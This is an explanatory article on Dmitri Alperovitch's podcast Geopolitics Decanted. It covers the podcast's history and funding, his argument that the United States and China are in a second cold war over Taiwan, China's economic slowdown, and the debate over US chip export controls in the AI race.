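# Geopolitics Decanted: Dmitri Alperovitch's podcast on war, China and technology

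## The podcast, its host and its record since 2022

*Geopolitics Decanted* is an interview podcast about war, the rivalry between great powers and the technologies that affect both. Its host, Dmitri Alperovitch, chairs Silverado Policy Accelerator, the non-profit Washington think tank that publishes it. Silverado released 82 episodes between March 2022 and the end of November 2026. About two thirds concern Russia and its war on Ukraine, and roughly a sixth concern China, Taiwan, computer chips or artificial intelligence. The rest cover subjects ranging from Iran's nuclear programme to American tariffs.

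The podcast began with the war in Ukraine, though its latest episodes and Alperovitch's 2024 book on how America can beat China could give the impression that it started as a China programme around 2023. On 6 March 2022, ten days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Alperovitch held a discussion about the state of the campaign on Twitter Spaces, the live audio rooms of the social network that is now X. He was joined by two analysts of the Russian military, Michael Kofman of the Center for Naval Analyses and Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Silverado Policy Accelerator posted the 98-minute recording, still the podcast's longest episode, as episode 1 on 11 March.

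More such discussions followed weekly. The episode list in Play Podcasts' *Geopolitics Decanted with Dmitri Alperovitch*, a directory's copy of the feed, includes Twitter Spaces recordings as late as 21 September 2022, and Kofman took part in 21 of that year's 33 episodes. Taiwan came up early as a place that might learn from Ukraine, when Kofman shared the fifth episode, on 3 April 2022, with Ivan Kanapathy, a former US military attaché in Taiwan. China first became the main subject of an episode on 15 October 2022, when a former Commerce Department official discussed new American restrictions on chip sales.

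SXSW's 2023 speaker biography, *Dmitri Alperovitch*, likewise described the podcast as "dedicated to expert analysis of the war in Ukraine" and put China among the "broader issues". In its anniversary letter that February, *Celebrating Silverado's Second Anniversary* (2023), Silverado Policy Accelerator credited its analysis of the invasion with making its name in geopolitics.

### The host

Alperovitch spent his childhood in Moscow, left Russia in 1994 at the age of 13 and later became a US citizen. His first career was in computer security, where much of his work was identifying which government was behind a break-in. At the security company McAfee he led the investigations of three Chinese espionage campaigns, which MIT Technology Review's *Dmitri Alperovitch* lists among his main achievements. Operation Aurora, which became public in January 2010, hit Google and about two dozen other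 companies. Night Dragon targeted Western oil and gas firms. Operation Shady RAT, which he described in an August 2011 report, reached at least 72 organisations, including defence contractors, the United Nations and the International Olympic Committee.

Alperovitch co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company, in late 2011 and became its chief technology officer. In a March 2021 interview with The Record, *CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch on his new policy accelerator*, he recalled that hardly anyone in the industry had been willing to publicly discuss state hackers at the time, and said he had wanted a company that would identify them. CrowdStrike's best-known case was the 2015 and 2016 breach of the Democratic National Committee, which the company traced to Russian intelligence. By the time he left in 2020, he had spent a decade investigating operations against American targets by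 China and Russia, the two countries that dominate the podcast.

Alperovitch was a computer-security specialist, not a military analyst. In December 2021, according to *Dmitri Alperovitch*, a biography from FPRI, the institute where Lee works, he publicly predicted that Vladimir Putin would invade Ukraine later that winter. He was among the first analysts to do so. Less than three months later he was leading weekly discussions of the invasion. One correct prediction is weak evidence of general foresight, but it probably helps explain why listeners turned to him for a programme about the war.

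Alperovitch argues his own position on China as well as interviewing others about it. *World on the Brink*, which he wrote with the journalist Garrett Graff and published on 30 April 2024, argues that the United States is already in a second cold war with China, and that it could become open war over Taiwan. That makes him a China hawk, someone who sees China as a strategic adversary and favours military deterrence and economic restrictions against it. He has also held advisory posts in the US government.

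The book and the podcast overlap a good deal. Of the 13 episodes from 22 September 2023 to publication day, 12 have a notice for the book in their descriptions, including those on Starlink in Ukraine and on North Korean missiles. The other has a notice for a Ukrainian drone charity. In the publication-day episode, Alperovitch and Graff discuss the book, and the episode includes an extract from the audiobook.

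### Silverado and its money

Alperovitch and Maureen Hinman co-founded Silverado Policy Accelerator, which dates its founding to 2020 and launched publicly on 24 February 2021. Alperovitch told The Record that the name comes from the Silverado Trail in Napa Valley, and that Silverado regularly served wine at its events because it loosens conversation. The "Decanted" in the podcast's title is presumably another reference to wine.

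Silverado Policy Accelerator says its mission is to advance American prosperity and competitiveness by speeding up policies that both parties can support. *Launch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator* (Stewart, 2021) listed three original fields of work: cybersecurity, trade and industrial security, and the overlap of economic and ecological security. Silverado now has four, including national security and a combined field for cybersecurity and AI.

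The term "accelerator" comes from start-up funding. Alperovitch complained to The Record that think tanks produce good ideas but don't follow through on them. Silverado would take up only proposals with political momentum and a real chance of passing, however good the others were. It would then work out which agency should act, under what authority, who would object and how to get round the objection. China was part of the plan from the start. Alperovitch called its rise the great challenge of the period and noted that both parties already regarded it as a strategic competitor. The podcast therefore comes from an organisation that wants particular policies adopted, not from a newsroom, even when its guests are independent scholars.

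It is harder to establish who pays for the podcast. Silverado is a charity and files a public annual tax return, Form 990. The 2022 return, as reproduced in Intellispect's *Silverado Policy Accelerator Inc*, shows total revenue of $1,385,788, including $1.38 million from gifts and grants, with no government funding. Alperovitch drew no salary for a post that took 15 hours a week. The return does not list the podcast's costs separately. Later returns, in Grantable's *Silverado Policy Accelerator Inc*, put revenue at $2.42 million in 2023 and $3.12 million in 2024. Revenue therefore more than doubled in two years, while the number of episodes fell by two thirds.

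Silverado's description of itself on its website names no donors. Cause IQ's *Silverado Policy Accelerator*, a profile on a site that tracks charities, lists a $1,380,000 grant from the American Endowment Foundation, the same amount as Silverado's total contributions in 2022. It is very likely the same money. But the foundation administers donor-advised funds, accounts through which private donors recommend gifts to charities, so the listing does not show whose money it was.

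About 40% of the 75 leading American foreign policy think tanks disclose no donors, according to *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), a release from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. There is no sign that a donor has shaped an episode of the podcast. But Alperovitch told The Record that some think tanks avoid the details of policy because of who funds them, and outsiders cannot check whether this is true of Silverado without a list of its donors.

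### Format and output

The format has barely changed. Alperovitch talks to one or two specialists about one subject, typically for 40 minutes to an hour. The shortest episode, on the trade truce that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in October 2025, lasts 23 minutes. He recorded three conversations on trains to and from Kyiv in the summer of 2023, and one at the White House that December. For a time each episode had its own music, usually chosen seriously but sometimes as a joke. The episode on the death of Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary group, has a funeral march by Richard Wagner.

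The most frequent helper is Patrick Gray, who hosts *Risky Business*, a podcast on information security. Gray is credited as a producer on an August 2022 episode and hosted twice in the summer of 2023, interviewing Alperovitch first about Prigozhin's mutiny and then about a trip to Kyiv. Gray also joined two interviews as a second interviewer and appeared once as a guest. Silverado's own staff also appear on the podcast. In January 2023, for instance, two of them presented Silverado Policy Accelerator's *How Russia Is Working Around Western Sanctions and Export Controls* (2023), an episode about a report that Silverado had just published.

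The podcast's written record consists of show notes, which are the publisher's descriptions of each episode, often with a list of timed chapters. They are good evidence of what an episode covers but much weaker evidence of what a guest argued, because Silverado writes them and a line such as "Why China Can't Blockade Taiwan" is also meant to attract listeners.

The yearly totals below come from the dates in the feed. Each episode is classified by its main topic, based on its title and show notes. This classification was made for the table and is not Silverado's.

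| Year | Episodes | Russia and Ukraine | China, Taiwan, chips or AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from March) | 33 | 29 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 25 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 2024 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2025 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2026 (to November) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 82 | 54 | 14 | 14 |

A few episodes could be counted under a different topic. The table lists a discussion of Ukraine's lessons for Taiwan under China, and one on relations between Moscow and Beijing under Russia. An interview with the National Security Agency's research director about quantum computing and AI is listed under AI. An episode from June 2026 is listed under Russia because it opens with a German war game about an attack on NATO, though much of it is about Taiwan. Moving any of these would change the totals by one or two, and Russia and Ukraine would still be far ahead.

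The podcast came out roughly every nine days in 2022 and now appears every few months. Most of the decline is in episodes on Ukraine, which made up 45 of the 58 episodes in the first two years and 9 of the 24 since. Episodes on China and technology also fell, from eight to six, but their share rose because the total shrank faster. Only the table's "other" category grew, from five episodes to nine, mostly on nuclear weapons and the wars with Iran.

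The podcast's coverage has two notable gaps, given that its current description lists semiconductors and strategic competition with China as topics. One is export controls, the rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. Washington has used them to deny China AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. The podcast devoted episodes to chips and the controls on them in October 2022 and on 25 April 2023, but none of the 40 episodes since has been mainly about chip controls. Some mention them in passing. For example, the short episode on the 2025 trade truce ends with a chapter of about three minutes on AI chip exports, according to the show notes on Play Podcasts.

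The other gap is in the podcast's coverage of AI. After its White House interview with the presidential adviser Ben Buchanan on 8 December 2023, the podcast released 24 episodes before the next one mainly about AI, around 23 November 2026. Buchanan returned for that episode with Teddy Collins, a former White House technology official who had been a guest on the podcast's first AI episode in May 2023. Apart from the NSA interview, every episode devoted to AI has featured one or both of these former Biden administration officials.

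## The case for treating China as a cold war rival

Alperovitch set out his position on China most fully in April 2024, in one episode with Sergey Radchenko, a historian of the Cold War, and another with Graff about *World on the Brink*. He calls the rivalry Cold War II and, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, dates it from about 2014. He thinks the United States can win without fighting, but only if it keeps China from invading Taiwan. The show notes for both episodes are mostly lists of topics, so his reasons are clearer from reviews of the book and two interviews he gave soon after it came out.

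Speaking to the American broadcaster PBS in Schifrin, Sagalyn and Dodd's *New book World on the Brink argues U.S. failing to deter Chinese...*, Alperovitch lists the resemblances between the U.S.-China rivalry and the first Cold War. He sees a struggle between authoritarian governments and democracies, an arms race in conventional and nuclear weapons, and a space race. The two countries also compete in trade, technology and espionage, and for global influence.

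Taiwan matters to this contest partly because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Alperovitch gives more weight to its location. He argues that if China held Taiwan, it could project power from the island's eastern shore, push American forces back towards Hawaii and dominate a region that produces half of the world's output. *World on the Brink*, a favourable review in the New York Journal of Books, also reports his arguments that Taiwan's democracy undermines the Chinese Communist Party's claim to rule and that the island's fall would lead neighbouring countries to accommodate Beijing.

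In the other interview, *The U.S., China and Avoiding World War III*, Alperovitch tells The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that seen from Beijing, a line of American troops and allies from Korea to the Philippines seems to hem in the Chinese navy. Taking Taiwan would break that line. He also thinks that Xi Jinping, like Putin, wants the conquest to happen under his own rule because of ego and a false view of history. No ruler of the mainland, he says, has ever fully controlled Taiwan. That claim depends heavily on the word "fully", since the Qing dynasty governed much of the island for about two centuries.

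### Invasion and how to deter it

In Alperovitch's scenario, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan starts with an airborne assault to seize ports and airfields, rather than a beach landing like Normandy. He walked Taiwan's beaches and concluded that most offer no good route inland, because troops who got ashore would face mountains, a river and tunnels. Storms also close the Taiwan Strait to most vessels for parts of the year. To occupy an island of 23 million people, China would need working ports and airfields to unload hundreds of thousands of troops with their armour and supplies. Once it had seized them, large ships and heavy transport aircraft would bring in the main force.

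The scenario is set just after the American election of November 2028. Many people in Washington had focused on 2027 instead, because William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told the Chinese military to be ready to invade by that year. The Graff episode covers why an invasion in 2027 is unlikely. Alperovitch told both interviewers that the dangerous period is 2028 to 2032. Those are probably Xi's last years in power, since he will be 79 in 2032.

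American intelligence agencies now agree with Alperovitch about 2027. According to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Intelligence*, their annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026 found that China does not plan to invade Taiwan that year and that Chinese officials see a high risk of failure. But the agencies also found no fixed timeline for unification, which gives little support to the four-year window that Alperovitch derives mainly from Xi's age. The Washington Times (2026) described the assessment as minimising the threat from China, and reported the agencies' finding that Chinese preparations for an invasion were making steady but uneven progress.

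Alperovitch's military strategy is deterrence by denial, which means convincing China that an invasion of Taiwan would fail. Taiwan would use mines and anti-ship missiles to sink the invasion fleet in the strait, and air defences to protect its cities. American missiles in Japan, the Philippines and Guam would also threaten Chinese ships. If the troops get ashore in large numbers, he told PBS, "it's game over". He would also threaten China with economic ruin even if an invasion succeeded, partly through technological leverage, including controls on chips.

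Alperovitch acknowledges that denial has a political weakness. He put the chance that an American president would order forces to fight for Taiwan at no better than 50/50. Missiles in Japan deter Xi only to the extent he believes someone will fire them. Alperovitch also thought Taiwan was preparing too slowly and spending too little on cheap weapons suited to a smaller defender.

More broadly, he wants the United States to out-innovate China, rebuild its arms industry, strengthen its alliances and avoid distractions. According to the New York Journal of Books review, avoiding distractions means continuing to help Ukraine while trying to pull Russia away from China, and accepting that Iran will get nuclear weapons. The United States did not follow his advice on Iran. By March 2026 the two countries were at war, and Alperovitch was recording an episode on how to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

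### Rivals that trade with each other

The obvious objection to the name Cold War II is that the United States and China depend on each other for goods that neither can quickly replace, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little. Alperovitch counts the trade war as a resemblance to the first Cold War, but it is better evidence of a difference, because two countries need to trade a lot before they can fight a trade war.

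In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Alperovitch rejects decoupling, the separation of the two economies, because China is too big and the United States would lose its leverage over Beijing. He instead proposes "unidirectional entanglement", in which China comes to rely more on the United States while the United States relies less on China. This answers the charge that he wants to copy the economic isolation of the Soviet bloc. But it describes an aim, and he says China is pursuing the same aim in reverse, so the two countries cannot both succeed.

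So far China has kept much of the leverage. By Alperovitch's figure, it processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that many industries need. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, a Reuters report on AsiaOne dated 21 November 2026, put rare-earth shipments far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Analysts told Reuters that Beijing holds back such concessions in case Washington hardens its position. Moscow never had comparable leverage over American industry, so a president who follows the old strategy of pressure and patience has to expect harm at home that Truman and Kennedy did not face.

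A harder problem for Alperovitch is defining victory. George Kennan, the American diplomat behind the policy of containment, expected the Soviet system to fail eventually if the West held firm. Alperovitch says that China will not collapse and may well last another 5,000 years. Yet the book recommends "waiting out the inevitable economic-driven decline", a line he defended when PBS read it back to him. The two positions are compatible if he expects China to weaken without collapsing, but then the United States has no obvious way of knowing when it has won.

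Peter Harris, a political scientist, presses this point in his review for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He finds two possible endings in the book. China could reform itself, which Alperovitch says nobody should count on, or it could stay under Communist rule and accept something short of dominance. Harris accepts much of the book, including its case that an invasion is a realistic prospect, and does not reject the Cold War label. But he doubts that a country can avoid distractions while trying to win the peace, the economic competition, the technological race and the contest for allies. The New York Journal of Books reviewer raises a more hawkish doubt, asking whether containment or Ronald Reagan's efforts to undermine Soviet power won the first Cold War.

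Harris also objects to Alperovitch's description of Taiwan as the Berlin of the new cold war, saying the book gives too little attention to scholars who think Americans exaggerate the island's importance. The comparison is also weak because the American commitment to West Berlin was firmer. The United States kept troops there alongside treaty allies, and a 50/50 estimate of whether Washington would fight for the city would have alarmed any NATO government. The United States ended its formal security relationship with Taiwan under President Carter, although Congress then passed a law to continue assistance.

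Relations between the two leaders have also become friendlier since 2024. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November, and in Shenzhen that month they held the first summit of China, the United States and Russia. In *The Shenzhen Summit Supplants Yalta*, Gardels (2026) interprets the meeting as a sign that great powers now accommodate one another's spheres of influence. If he is right, "cold war" is the wrong name for the relationship, because China and the United States are dividing up the world rather than competing for all of it.

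The summit alone does not establish that. American and Soviet leaders also met repeatedly during the détente of the 1970s, when both sides tried to reduce tension but remained rivals. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *New Secrets From the Cold War and Lessons for Cold War II* (2024) lists the possible revival of détente among the subjects Alperovitch discussed with Radchenko. The two governments also left their main technology disputes unsettled, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An American rule restricting China's access to AI chips took effect the day the two presidents met.

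An American retreat on Taiwan would be stronger evidence for Gardels's view, and it would remove the political support that deterrence by denial needs. In Shenzhen, Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan, and Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that China had already gained room to maneuver on the issue.

### Blockade and attrition

China might not need to invade Taiwan, because it could try to cut off the island's fuel and trade with warships or a quarantine, in which its coast guard would stop and inspect vessels. Two of the podcast's guests have played down this danger. In March 2023, Vincent Chao, a Taiwanese politician and former diplomat, explained why a blockade is not the major threat to the island. In February 2024, Ivan Kanapathy discussed why a blockade or quarantine is unlikely to succeed, according to the show notes on Play Podcasts. His episode also describes an invasion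 as one of the most difficult military operations in history, so he did not doubt a blockade because he thought invading would be easy.

Chinese planners take the option of a blockade seriously. *Lights Out* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that a "joint blockade campaign" is one of five types of joint campaign in Chinese military writing. China appears to have rehearsed one in exercises since August 2022.

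The think tank ran 26 war games, each simulating 20 weeks. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) describes scenarios ranging from coast guard inspections to an all-out military effort with missile strikes on American and Japanese bases. Taiwan's electricity production could fall to 20% of its normal level, at which point all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop.

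Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out* that a Chinese blockade would still be neither low-risk nor low-cost, because each side would feel pressure to escalate, which could lead to a large-scale war. They and their co-author still think China may prefer a blockade to an invasion in the near term, according to *Lights Out Over the Strait*, Defence Matters' summary of their work.

Kanapathy and the war-gamers disagree less than it seems. Kanapathy's episode is about whether a blockade would work, while the think tank's report also considers whether China might try one. A blockade could be the more likely form of attack and still fail, and it would do enormous damage even then. The practical difference is in what Taiwan should buy. Anti-ship missiles are the right defence against an invasion fleet, but to withstand a blockade Taiwan also needs large fuel reserves and a way to get supply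 ships through.

The podcast has since raised doubts about denial. In June 2026 Alperovitch and his guest Franz-Stefan Gady, a European military analyst, debated whether denial alone is enough to win. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *How Russia Could Beat NATO, War of Attrition Over Taiwan* (2026) describes sinking the invasion fleet as "the easy part". The hard part comes afterwards, when the United States has used up its precision munitions and Xi refuses to give up. If neither side can end the war, the one with the weaker arms industry suffers more.

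This seriously qualifies what Alperovitch said on PBS in 2024, when he believed that Taiwan could win if it sank the ships. He partly anticipates the problem in his book, where he calls for building more weapons faster, but he presents the larger arms industry as part of a plan to prevent war. In Gady's scenario, that industry is also needed to survive a war after deterrence has failed and the first battle has gone well. China could still fire missiles and harass shipping after losing its fleet, so a failed invasion might turn into the blockade that Kanapathy thought unpromising. Whether the blockade worked would then depend on how much each side had left to fight with.

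### How fast China is growing

Alperovitch's strategy of patience assumes that time favours the United States, and two economists on the podcast have supported him to different degrees. Alicia García-Herrero, who specialises in China, appeared in November 2023. According to the episode's show notes, China has exhausted its growth potential and faces a long slowdown that more government spending will not fix. The collapse of the property boom will probably not cause a dire crisis, but the full effect of an ageing population is still to come, and productivity is not improving.

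Logan Wright of Rhodium Group, a research firm, went further in August 2026. He thinks the credit expansion that drove China's boom has been winding down since 2018. It was the largest on record, equal to about a third of world GDP over eight years. According to Silverado Policy Accelerator, he estimates that China's economy is now growing by 1.5 to 2% a year, compared with an official figure of about 5%. He expects falling prices, large deficits that achieve less each year and a lost decade like Japan's but, like García-Herrero, no sudden crash.

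At Wright's growth rates of 1.5% to 2% a year, China's economy would be 16% to 22% bigger after ten years, compared with 63% bigger at the official rate of 5%. If the American economy grows by 2% a year, China's output would grow by about a third relative to America's over that decade at the official rate, but would not gain on it at Wright's rates.

Some of Wright's evidence is less relevant to that gap. He points out that China's share of world GDP peaked at 18.5% in 2021 and has fallen since, but that share depends on prices and exchange rates as well as output. If Chinese output grew by 5% while prices fell by 1%, China's economy would grow by about 4% in dollars at a constant exchange rate. An American economy with 2% output growth and 3% inflation would grow by about 5%. The Chinese economy would then shrink relative to the American one even if China's official growth rate were accurate.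 Defenders of the official figure could therefore accept the fall in China's share without accepting Wright's estimate.

They could also point to purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries and puts China's economy ahead of America's. Wright answers that this method makes an economy with falling prices look stronger than it is. That may be a good reason to compare the two countries' financial weight in dollars, but it doesn't establish how fast Chinese output is growing.

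Wright's figures on credit are more useful, because they test the common claim that China has replaced property with electric cars, batteries and AI. The strategic industries' share of local-government revenue bonds rose only from 2% to 6%, while the share of loans at or below the prime rate, the benchmark for good borrowers, climbed to 59%. Wright takes this as a sign that lenders are sparing weak borrowers rather than moving money to productive ones. The figures are good evidence of waste but weaker evidence for a growth rate as exact as 1.5 to 2%, since manufacturers can also fund expansion from profits or private investment.

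A country's total economic output is a rough guide to the military threat it poses. Alperovitch himself says that China dominates nearly every part of the clean-energy industry and could soon dominate the production of ordinary chips. If Gady is right about a long war, factories in industries like these matter more than overall economic growth, and a country can have plenty of them while its households and property developers struggle.

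Economic decline could make Xi more cautious or more willing to go to war. Wright thinks that China's exports are competitive because demand at home is weak, so Chinese factories need foreign customers. They would lose many of those customers in a war, which gives Xi a reason for caution when the economy slows. But a leader who expects his country to weaken relative to its rival may decide to act while he still can. Alperovitch already thinks Xi's age gives him a deadline. Expecting decline would add an economic one, and would make the years of waiting the most dangerous part of Alperovitch's strategy.

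But the closing-window argument holds only if Xi believes figures like Wright's rather than those of his own statisticians. Events so far also give it little support. Wright dates the slowdown to 2018, and eight years later American intelligence still found no plan to invade in 2027. That is weak reassurance, because the Chinese military may not have been ready.

### The trade truce forecast

In the episode of 31 October 2025, Alperovitch and Sarah Stewart, Silverado's chief executive and a former American trade negotiator, discussed the trade truce that Trump and Xi had just agreed in South Korea. One chapter is titled "Why This Truce Is Unlikely to Last a Year".

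The year-long truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, Beijing extended its side for two months, as the two governments had agreed in September. gCaptain's *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026), another Reuters report, lists the terms. China kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended and a 10% tariff in force, and continued its waivers on exports of certain critical minerals until 10 January 2027. It also held off on special port fees for American-linked ships and on measures against some American companies. On 21 November the truce was still in force, though Reuters called it fragile.

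Stewart was more accurate in calling it a truce, not a deal. China was on track to meet its promise to buy soybeans in 2026 but had delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases. The two sides had not finalised a $60 billion package of tariff cuts they proposed in September. The chapter just before the forecast is about China's record of keeping its commitments, which suggests that Stewart expected broken promises to end the truce. Instead, Washington tolerated them. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises step by step, which gives both governments a reason to keep talking.

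The truce could still fail. American courts have struck down some of Trump's tariffs, and China has warned that it may adjust its own if Washington replaces them under another law. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and Reuters reported that an extension of the truce would probably wait until then.

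## Chip export controls and the AI race

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued more than 100 pages of export controls on chips and the machines that make them. Eight days later Alperovitch and Stewart discussed the rules with Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce who had overseen export controls. The episode was the first of six that deal mainly with chips or AI.

The rules required a licence to send China the fastest AI chips. They also covered such chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, needed permission to produce them for Chinese designers. Chinese factories could no longer freely buy American tools for making advanced memory or newer generations of processors, labelled 14 or 16 nanometres and below. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to help Chinese factories make these chips.

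Silverado describes the rules as "now crippling" Chinese chip companies in its show notes for the 2022 Geopolitics Decanted episode *How America Pulled the Plug on China's Chips Sector*. The limit on American help probably explains the urgency, because Chinese plants relied on American engineers to install and maintain their machines and could lose those engineers within days. But the description was premature, because exports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, points this out in the late 2025 interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, and says Washington might restrict one factory but leave out the one across the street.

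Ben Buchanan, who was in the small White House group that pushed for the controls, largely accepts this criticism. He tells Schneider that a more aggressive policy would have been to ban chipmaking equipment outright instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies also make it. He would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, a couple of years sooner. He also wishes the 2022 rules had used the measure that officials adopted in 2023, which accounts for a chip's processing power relative to its area.

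### The silicon shield

In its notes for the Wolf episode, Silverado also ranks the rules among the most valuable steps Washington could have taken to discourage China from invading Taiwan. It gives no reason, but two are plausible. Fast chips have military uses, and Buchanan says officials cited nuclear weapons and code-breaking to justify the controls. China would also suffer more from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories if it could not make advanced chips itself.

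The second reason is a version of the silicon shield, the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan from attack. Alperovitch discussed it in April 2023 with Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. The notes for Geopolitics Decanted's *How China Plans to Win the Chip War* (2023) list why Taiwan chose to undermine its own shield as a topic. American export controls can also undermine the shield, and with it the kind of deterrence that might justify them. The shield restrains China only as long as China benefits from Taiwan's factories, and every chip that Washington stops TSMC from selling to Chinese customers reduces what China would lose in a war.

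Miller and Alperovitch also discussed whether the United States would destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China conquered the island. That threat would matter most to a leader who wanted Taiwan for its chips. Alperovitch thinks Xi wants it mainly for other reasons, including its location and Xi's own place in history. If he is right, chips can do only a little to deter Xi.

The shield may do more to keep the United States involved. The early 2024 episodes with Kanapathy and Graff cover why dependence on Taiwanese chips will not end in the foreseeable future, according to the notes on Play Podcasts. American firms need those factories whether or not Chinese firms can use them. The April 2023 notes also list China's options for retaliating against the controls, and in 2025 Beijing found that rare earths gave it a powerful one.

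### Have the controls slowed China's AI?

A week after the Miller episode, Alperovitch interviewed Collins, a former Google DeepMind researcher and White House official. They discussed how AI would change armies and societies, and how hard it is to move a system from simulation to the physical world. They also covered the "triad" behind recent progress: algorithms and the people who devise them, data, and compute (processing power).

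The case for the controls depends on the importance of computing power to AI. Buchanan argued in 2020 that American policymakers should focus less on data and more on computing power, because research that year had shown that AI models improved predictably as developers used more of it. If that is right, a country with fewer good chips will have weaker models or get comparable ones later.

Buchanan and Collins returned to the podcast in November 2026, two weeks after their book, *The Bitter Struggle: Superintelligence, Superpowers, and the Fate of the World*, came out. According to Silverado Policy Accelerator's show notes, they and Alperovitch debated whether the controls had meaningfully slowed China. *The Bitter Struggle* (Buchanan and Collins, 2026) argues that democracies must not lose the contest over AI, and that a million chips can matter more than a million troops.

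The best evidence that the controls work is a hardware study from the research group Epoch AI. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, with up to 286 megawatts of power for computing equipment, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

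China could build more sites of moderate size, so comparing two sites does not show how the countries compare overall. But Huawei would still have to supply the chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips each company makes by their performance and find that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve greatly by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit the main ways it could expand.

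China has plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a power boom that could help China narrow the gap, and Buchanan says China is "crushing" the United States on energy production. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more affordable to run, but it doesn't help with chips that Huawei cannot make.

China trails America by much less in models than in hardware. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), calls it probably the most capable Chinese model. A joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. McGuire thinks China is staying six to eight months behind overall and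 not losing ground.

He does not see this as a failure of the controls. The White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 in Thailand on banned American chips, using data obtained by distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can collect those outputs by sending the stronger model up to millions of queries. McGuire notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. He concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology as it tries to keep up.

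Critics can use the same facts to argue that the controls leak. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, reports that Chinese customers were renting foreign computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that smuggled chips and distillation also helped Chinese companies stay close to the American frontier. The controls are weak partly because of poor enforcement. Buchanan says that the best argument against them would have been that the American government could not enforce them, and that the responsible bureau is chronically underfunded. He rejects the argument, but the rented chips are good evidence for it.

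The controls' defenders also have a stake in the debate. Buchanan names McGuire and Collins as members of the group that pushed for the controls, so all three are judging their own work. Buchanan also discloses that he advises Anthropic, which would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. These interests don't make them wrong, and Epoch AI's estimates support their claims about hardware.

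Critics also say the controls cost American companies sales. Wolf discussed how to avoid shutting them out of foreign markets in *Getting Export Controls Right, With Kevin Wolf* (2023), a podcast from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, had argued in a paper that July that the controls shrink the markets American chipmakers need to survive. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the sales lost from a sharp break with the Chinese economy at more than $1 trillion over a decade, though controls on advanced chips are far narrower. Nvidia's value still rose, by Schneider's figures, from $500 billion when officials were working on the policy to $5 trillion in late 2025. Customers elsewhere wanted all the AI chips it could supply, but companies that sell chipmaking equipment may not have the same demand.

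Critics also say that the controls push China towards self-reliance. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but Chinese AI companies had little reason to choose Huawei's chips until the controls restricted their access to Nvidia's. Parekh describes Huawei as increasingly central to their remaining options, now that Washington and American AI developers are trying to cut off their other sources. But by Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei will make far too few chips to match Nvidia.

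### Closing the loopholes

American policy changed direction several times before it addressed rented computing power. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule that formally replaced most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026.

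Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 H100s would reach it, based on Nvidia's published specifications. That is far too few to train a frontier model, and less than a thousandth of what Chinese customers were renting. Data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

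The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

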